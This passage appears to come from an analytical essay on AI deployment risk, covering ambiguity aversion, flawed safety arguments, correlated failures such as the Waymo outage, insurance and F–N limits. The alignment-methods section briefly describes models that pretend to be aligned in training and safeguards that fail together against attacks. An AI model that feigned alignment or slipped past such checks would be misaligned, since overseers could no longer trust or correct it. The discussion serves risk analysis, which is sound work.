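where a measures the aversion to ambiguity. When a is close to zero, the result is the ordinary average, and when a is very large, it approaches the worst case.

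| Rule | Value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 5% weight on the high estimate | 0.4 | Release |
| Average, equal weights | −4.05 | Wait |
| Worst case | −9 | Wait |
| Best and worst cases, 25% weight on the worst | −1.6 | Wait |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, a = 0.1 | 0.09 | Release |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, a = 0.2 | −0.46 | Wait |

The smooth rule is the most flexible, but nobody has an obvious reason to choose 0.1 over 0.2, and the decision changes at about 0.12.

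### When the harm from waiting is ambiguous too

The worst-case rule favors delay in the example only because the example treats waiting as safe. Suppose instead that the system would help defenders prevent an attack that would cause a loss of 100 units, whether or not the system has a flaw. Estimates of the chance of that attack during the delay range from 0.1% to 12%. At worst, waiting is now worth −12 and release is still worth −9, so the rule favors release.

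If the highest estimate for the attack were 8% instead of 12%, the rule would again favor waiting. The decision depends on comparing the two most pessimistic estimates, which are often the least reliable. Each side has a reason to exaggerate the danger of the option it dislikes.

A limited release can sometimes improve the worst cases of both releasing and delaying. Giving a model to trusted defenders first, as OpenAI did with the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra, reduces the danger of an attack during the delay without exposing everyone to a possible flaw.

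### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person should act on a single probability for each event, however poor the evidence, and revise it as evidence arrives. They object that ambiguity aversion can make people waste money. Suppose someone with a bet on "red or yellow" from Ellsberg's urn pays a dollar to exchange it for "black or yellow". A referee looks at the ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The bet can now win only if the ball is black, and the same aversion leads the person to pay another dollar to switch back to red. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so the first dollar would still have been wasted.

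Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a coin flip can remove the ambiguity. Anyone who flips a coin to choose between betting on black and yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of the two colors. A bet on red has the same chance, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra for it.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that a person who foresees the referee's announcement can decide in advance not to switch. A company can do the same by committing to a decision rule before testing. Raiffa's coin works because the bettor may choose either color, whereas a developer cannot choose how an unknown danger will turn out. Most importantly, the developer may have no good evidence for choosing one probability over another, and in the release example, weights of 5% and 50% on the high estimate lead to opposite decisions.

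The Bayesian objection is a strong point about consistency, but it offers little help in choosing the weights. Bayesians also have a reason to care about ambiguity, because further research can reduce it. With the 5% weight, waiting to learn which estimate was right before deciding would raise the expected value from 0.405 to 0.855 units, provided the research cost nothing.

### When the safety argument is wrong

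Experts sometimes calculate a probability so low that ambiguity seems not to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the disaster happens, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated.

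A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, although lives depended on it. An argument can contain calculation errors, rest on a wrong theory, or apply a good theory through a poor model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model omitted a reaction involving lithium-7.

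If a calculated risk of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. With a calculated risk of 50%, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Correcting for possible error matters far less for estimates as high as those in the Delphi study.

A developer's safety argument is probably less reliable than a published calculation in physics, because testing is limited. If a safety case puts the risk of a release at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 10%, the total risk is just over 1%, which exceeds the break-even probability in the earlier example. Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million would be much harder to meet. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 1,000, the risk with a flawed argument would have to be below one in 100,000.

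Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't prohibit every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also consider how the estimate in the example would change if their own paper were probably wrong. Even with a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

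### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse and set off a chain reaction throughout the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe did the calculation. Bethe recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found a chain reaction "incredibly unlikely".

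Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule out that the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, would ignite the atmosphere. A secret 1946 report compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy hot air would lose as radiation. The loss was always greater, even though the report assumed that nitrogen fused quite easily. Measurements in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less easily than the report had assumed.

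Exaggerating the danger in this way protected the argument against errors in the numbers, but not against a process that nobody had thought of. The physicists did overlook one process, though it posed no risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), they did not consider that neutrons from the bomb would turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14.

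A popular story credits Compton with a numerical threshold. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes this passage, while Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, so the story is weak evidence that anyone used such a limit. The limit would also have been very permissive, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

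Bethe was right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in the terms of Ord and colleagues, "impossible" means that P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is zero. Before the measurements, there was still some chance that the argument was wrong.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the physicists as a model for AI because they investigated the danger until the evidence could support a decision. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. The physicists could reduce their question to whether air gains or loses energy, but AI researchers have no comparable equation for predicting whether a system will escape human control.

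### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. One influential paper's main upper limit on the probability was two in 100 million. Kent calculated in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this limit still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Another group's most conservative limit allowed for 60,000. The true risk may have been zero, but these limits alone did not show that it was acceptable. Kent argues that consistency with radiation safety would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in a million billion.

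Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that no single argument could support such a low figure. They count about 30 steps in the strangelet calculation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

Much of the reassurance about colliders comes from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that the Sun has experienced about 7 billion times as many such collisions as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would produce in ten years.

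Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planet-destroying disasters were common, only people on surviving planets could consider the question. They used the ages of planets to calculate a new limit on how often such disasters occur, and Ord and colleagues treat this as a successful correction. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* finds a fundamental error in the new calculation, so the correction may also be flawed.

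For the LHC, the main worry was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the official safety argument moved from the theory that small black holes evaporate, in 2003, to an argument from cosmic rays in 2008, using work by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Ord and colleagues praise that work for combining several arguments. The first is that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, those that cosmic rays create should keep their electric charge and stop inside the Earth, which has survived. If they are both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument also avoids most of Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, because people would still exist to notice if distant stars had disappeared.

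Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such a number means little if the assumptions behind it are much less certain. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), one of those assumptions is special relativity, which is extremely well tested but hardly certain to 40 decimal places.

Ord and colleagues considered when switching on the LHC would be justified if society accepted up to 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but admitted that nobody knew what the figure should be. Their conclusion seems too strict, because many flawed arguments have true conclusions. Still, their formula shows that finding independent safety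 arguments would help more than lowering the first argument's estimate of the risk.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, unlikely disasters can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. In his model of climate change, people should give up an infinite amount today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

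The extra unit is worth most in futures where people are very poor. If relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth. The table multiplies each value by an invented probability.

| Future consumption, compared with today | Value of an extra unit | Chance, fat tail | Contribution | Chance, thin tail | Contribution |
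|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

In the fat-tailed case, each worse future adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit. In the thin-tailed case, the total levels off at about 11. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when data are scarce, because people who cannot be sure how variable the climate is must leave some probability for far greater extremes than they have seen.

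The theorem assumes that the risk has a fat tail, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people get poorer, and that consumption has no lower limit. William Nordhaus replied that extreme events dominate the analysis only under special conditions, including strong risk aversion and a society that cannot learn about the danger and act in time. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of an extra unit has a maximum, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that once people have saved enough to guarantee a small minimum, each further unit has a finite value, so society need not give up everything even if the first unit has infinite value.

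These replies refute the literal conclusion, and Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending either. But the answer still depends largely on the assumption about the worst possible outcome, which has the least evidence behind it. The fat-tailed total is 1,110 if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of today's level, but 11,110 if it can fall to a ten-thousandth.

The same problem arises when people treat human extinction as an infinite loss. The break-even probability is then zero, so any chance that a release causes extinction rules out the release. But if delay also carries some chance of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop, both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. One sensible response is to compare the two probabilities, but that again requires estimating them.

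### What remains of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

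The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, because banning a technology can also cause serious harm. This objection succeeds against using the strong version as a general rule for deployment decisions. The worst-case rule has a similar problem, since it fails to favor delay once waiting is dangerous too. Sunstein's objection has little force against the Rio Declaration's version, which covers only cost-effective measures and allows people to weigh the alternatives.

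Precaution is also easier to justify when it sacrifices little and can be reversed. A developer who postpones a release for a month of testing needs much weaker evidence of danger than a government that bans a whole class of models. The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice is a moderate precaution of this kind, because it makes a company act before its tests show that a model is dangerous.

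Precaution can also apply to how people assess a danger. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and including experts who have no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would criticize each other's work over several rounds. A company could adopt both practices without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

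## How correlation changes the risk

Suppose a model runs in a million deployments, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one death. If the deployments fail independently, an average of about one person dies per year. The average is the same if they can only fail together, but then each year has a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and otherwise has none.

| Deaths in a year | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all fail together |
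|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Exactly one | 37% | Zero |
| Two or more | 26% | 1 in 1 million |
| Ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |
| One million | Practically zero | 1 in 1 million |

The expected loss is one death a year in both cases, so a developer who compares only expected losses and benefits would treat the two cases alike. Some people think a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones, which is a value judgment. But correlation can also change the expected loss.

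### The variance formula

Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. If N deployments each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, the number of failures has

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is what the variance would be if failures were independent. The bracket is large when N is large, even if ρ is small, because each deployment can fail along with any of the N − 1 others. In the example, the standard deviation is 1 death if ρ is zero and 1,000 deaths if ρ is 1.

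Even a correlation of 0.001, which few tests could detect, raises the standard deviation to about 32 deaths. It also means that if one particular deployment fails, we should expect about 1,000 others to fail in the same year.

The variance does not show how bad the worst case is. An event that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years averages one death a year, with a variance of about 1,000. A hazard that usually kills about one person a year but has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing a million has about the same average and variance. An F–N curve would show the difference.

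### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, each robot has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. The operator has 20 repair crews, each able to attend to one robot a day. A breakdown costs $1,000 if a crew attends to it and $10,000 if none is free.

If the robots fail independently, about ten break down each day, and the crews can almost always rescue them all. The expected loss is about $10,000 a day. If all 1,000 robots fail together on 1% of days, the crews can rescue only 20 of them, and the loss on such a day is $9.82 million. Each robot is as reliable as before, but the expected loss is $98,200 a day, nearly ten times as high.

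Correlation raises the expected loss when each additional failure does more harm than the one before, and lowers it when the first failure does most of the harm. If a service depended on many systems that each failed on one day in 100, and any single failure closed the service for the day, independent failures would close it nearly every day, while fully correlated failures would close it on one day in 100.

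### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited for a response.

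The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stoppages, and some cars stopped more than once.

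The rescue system could not handle the demand. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for its entire fleet. City staff called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

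On an ordinary day, a car that stops for a minute to ask for help does little harm. Requests arrive at different times, so a small team can handle them. The power cut made hundreds of cars need help at once, while traffic and emergency calls made help harder to provide. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed, which cut some cars off from their base. None of this would show up in Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles.

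Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A pilot with a few dozen cars probably would not have revealed the problem, because so few cars could not have sent enough requests to overwhelm the assistants. A staged release can find a flaw that every copy shares, but it may miss one that appears only at scale.

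Shared software also makes repairs easier. Waymo can now send outage information to its whole fleet, so cars do not need to request help at dark signals. But a faulty update could reach every car just as quickly, and a fix for one shared cause of failure may not help with another. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

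A similar failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the road. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries, though according to local media some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributes the failure to a lost connection to the company's cloud platform, which triggered a rule telling each car to stop where it was. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but much less safe when 100 cars do it on main roads at the same time. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

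### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. According to nuclear plants' risk assessments, such failures are the main reason backup systems are unavailable when needed. At Fukushima in 2011, for example, a single tsunami left only one of the plant's emergency diesel generators working.

The simplest way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure probability, q, into two parts. A share β comes from a common cause and the rest is independent. The model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, explains. With n layers of protection, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

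βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose an AI model has three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If the safeguards are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. If 10% of each safeguard's misses have a cause that all three share, that cause alone lets one attack in 1,000 through.

| Safeguards | No shared cause | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
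| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When safeguards share 10% of their misses, adding more than two barely reduces the risk further. Reducing the shared proportion to 1% cuts the risk about tenfold, as much as making all three safeguards ten times more reliable while leaving the shared proportion at 10%.

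It is very hard to prove that safeguards are independent. At a 1% miss rate, shared causes add no more than one in a million to the risk only if β, the fraction of misses with a shared cause, is at most 0.01%, or one in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take about 30,000 misses, none with a shared cause, and therefore about 3 million attacks.

The model is crude because it assumes a common cause defeats either every component or none. Nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed versions, which estimate separately how often a fault disables two components, three, and so on. These analysts have decades of reactor failure records to draw on. AI developers have no comparable database, so any value of β they choose is largely a guess.

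### Shared weaknesses in alignment methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) look for common causes of failure by comparing seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include sudden jumps in ability, models that pretend to be aligned during training, and models that behave well in training but not in new situations.

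Three cheap methods that fit into standard training share most of their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai think five of the seven conditions could make all three fail, so a developer who uses them together may have much less protection than the number of methods suggests.

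Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. It may fail against early deception but is less vulnerable to several conditions that could defeat debate. Of the conditions compared, only dangerous generalization from training threatens both methods.

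These judgments come from theoretical analysis, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. A shared weakness in their table means that a condition has a non-negligible chance of defeating both methods. The table doesn't estimate how likely the condition is or how often both methods would fail, so it can suggest where to look for common causes but cannot provide a value for β.

Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its failures differ from those of existing methods. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 1% of attacks. If a second safeguard also misses 1% but shares half its misses with the first, about 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the second safeguard instead misses 5% but fails independently of the first, 0.05% get past both.

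They conclude that, other things being equal, companies whose safety methods are highly correlated should be more cautious about deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe. This follows from expected loss alone, because correlation makes it more likely that every method fails at once.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using one company's model to check another's may not avoid common causes of failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

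In one study, models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. This suggests that better models may not be better at checking one another, although the study predates today's strongest systems and did not test dangerous behavior.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the grader.

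Ten copies of a model can be little more useful than one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between copies. Dividing ten by the bracketed term in the variance formula, 1 + 9 × 0.68, gives the equivalent of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The same correction reduces the effective size of a large set of similar test prompts. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

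#### Monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent but less accurate judgments would.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic's doctors miss a disease in 3% of patients, while an AI system misses it in 2%. Each clinic does better with the AI, but a patient who gets a second opinion at another clinic is worse off if both clinics use it. The AI misses the disease in the same 2% of patients at both clinics, whereas doctors who make independent mistakes would both miss it in only 0.09%.

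Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Some of that difference is harmless or even desirable, since accurate employers would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

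#### How much agreement is too much?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two models each miss 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 25% of the time. Both are wrong on 10.25% of questions, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent across all questions, only because the same questions are hard for both.

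The objection matters most for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But two forecasters who both correctly gave an event a 70% chance would make the same error whether or not it happened. High correlation can therefore come from outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

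The objection is less reassuring for safeguards. If two models miss the same attack because it is hard to detect, the attack still gets through. The cause of the shared failure mostly affects how to fix it. Using another company's model may help if the two models learned the same mistake from similar data, but not if the task is too hard for all current models.

### Committees of AI reviewers

Shared errors also affect how many reviewers should have to approve a system or an action. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compares rules that require different numbers of approvals, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct.

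They assume that each model gives every case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. The correlation between these scores averaged about 0.6 for models from different families, and it was close to 1 for repeated runs of the same model. If independent reviewers are each right more than half the time, a large enough majority will almost never be wrong. With correlated scores, even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

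Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r)

where a is each reviewer's accuracy, r is the correlation between the scores, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and r is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% for one reviewer to about 14% for an unlimited number.

Correlation can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. In an invented example, five reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of approving a safe system. An unsafe system has a 10% chance of having a flaw that none of them can see, in which case all five approve it. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance of approving it.

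A 5–0 vote then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 3, while a 4–1 vote multiplies them by about 71. The 4–1 vote is stronger evidence because the one objection shows that the reviewers are not all blind to the same flaw. Li and Hai show that this kind of reversal can occur when errors are more correlated for bad cases than for good ones.

In their data, however, most of the improvement over a simple majority came from choosing the number of approvals according to how harmful false acceptance and false rejection are. This reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale while treating errors as independent. Modeling the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. An organization that always uses majority votes should probably first work out how much worse one type of error is than the other. Correlation still changed the best number of approvals in 41% of cases,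 and its effect could be larger for rare catastrophic flaws, which the four tasks did not include.

### How insurers treat correlated losses

Insurance depends on most customers not making claims at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so reserves of $130 million will cover nearly every year. If the correlation between claims is 0.1, the standard deviation is $315 million. If the claims all come together, the insurer needs $10 billion about once a century.

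Selling more policies solves the problem only when claims are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays more than three times the expected payment no matter how many customers the insurer has. The insurer must then charge for the extra capital it needs or limit what it covers.

Insurers worry that AI losses will be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once would be harder to absorb. One reason to expect such claims, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, is that an AI system may repeat a mistake across a company's whole customer base before anyone notices.

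Three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from standard liability policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Since January 2026, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional and that many ordinary policies still cover AI losses.

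Specialized policies exist but are small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover that nobody sells. Some people in the industry have called for the US government to cover part of the liability. The correlation problem remains even with a limit on each policy, since one fault could lead to $50 billion in claims across 1,000 policies of $50 million each.

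The economist Martin Eling draws a similar distinction in a study summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. In the study, errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable to insure, but failures that hit many organizations at once are much harder. It recommends narrow policies, low limits and prices based on disaster scenarios.

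Correlation alone can make a modest expected loss uninsurable, so a lack of insurance does not show that AI has a high expected loss. The existence of a policy also does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million has good reason to examine how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but little financial reason to examine whether the model could cause $50 billion in damage.

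### Risk over many releases

Correlation between successive releases can lower the total risk. Suppose a developer releases 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that can happen only once. If the risks are independent, the chance of disaster over the series is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.05%.

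Now suppose that every release depends on the same safety method. There is a 1% chance that the method doesn't work, in which case the first release will cause the disaster. The risk over all 20 releases is then still only 1%, because if the first model is safe, the others will be too.

Intermediate cases are more realistic. In the third row of the table, there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, and a flawed method leads to disaster in 10% of releases. Each release without a disaster is then some evidence that the method works.

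| What the risk depends on | First release | Eleventh release, after ten without disaster | All 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| One method, 1% chance of a fatal flaw | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| One method, 10% chance of a flaw that strikes 10% of the time | 1% | 0.4% | 9% |
| An unknown danger level of ability | 1% | 1.1% | 20% |

The last row shows how a good record can mislead. Suppose each release is more capable than the one before, and there is a 20% chance that models become disastrous at one of 20 levels of ability, with each level equally likely. Ten releases without a disaster rule out the first ten levels, but the risk at the next level rises slightly, because any danger that exists must lie in the remaining levels.

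A record of past deployments without disaster is most informative about a new model when that model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter for safety. This record is weaker evidence if a disaster would have left nobody to observe it, or if the harm takes years to appear.

A developer that changes its safety method with every release also loses much of the evidence from earlier releases. The new method may be better, but it has no track record. Keeping the old method and adding the new one as another layer would preserve more of that evidence, provided that the new method does not interfere with the old one.

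## Whether deaths in one event should count for more

The expected loss is one death a year whether the million deployments fail separately or all fail together once in a million years. A capability threshold also treats the two cases alike, because a model's test scores don't depend on how many copies are running. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal. An F–N limit can distinguish the two cases, depending on its slope.

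### What the slope of an F–N line means

Regulators usually draw an F–N limit as a line of the form

F(N) = C/N^α

where F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. C sets the height of the line and α its steepness, so the slope on the graph is −α. The table extends HSE's limit of one 50-death accident in 5,000 years in both directions, well beyond its intended use.

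| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 trillion |

Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same at every point on a line of slope −1. Here the product is 0.01 deaths a year. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, calls such a limit risk neutral. Slopes steeper than −1 reflect catastrophe aversion, a preference for many separate deaths over the same expected number in one event. With a slope of −2, for example, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

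With a slope of −1, separate failures and a joint failure of the million deployments both exceed the limit by the same factor of 100. Separate failures cause about one fatal accident a year, where the limit is one a century. With a slope of −2, separate failures are only twice as frequent as the limit allows, while the joint failure is two million times as likely as it allows.

A regulator who chooses the steeper line tolerates 50-death accidents 400 million times as often as a million-death event. That makes sense only if the one event is as bad as all those accidents together, which would kill 20 billion people, more than twice the world's population. For an accident that kills 1,000, the same slope implies the equivalent of 20,000 deaths, which is easier to defend. A slope that seems reasonable for chemical plants can therefore be extreme for AI disasters.

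### Reasons to give large disasters more weight

The President and Vice President of the United States do not fly together, because one crash could kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite case in 1968. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that everyone lives and a 25% chance that everyone dies. Schelling thought they should fly together, since they would then be very unlikely to lose one another.

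Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use both examples to show that people may reasonably want to avoid simultaneous deaths in one situation and prefer them in another. The difference seems to depend on what happens to the survivors. A country that loses one leader still has the other, but if both die, they are hard to replace. The same could be true of doctors or the engineers who run a power grid. Their colleagues can train replacements if they die one at a time, but if most of them die in the same week, the knowledge may be lost and many other people may die for lack of care or electricity.

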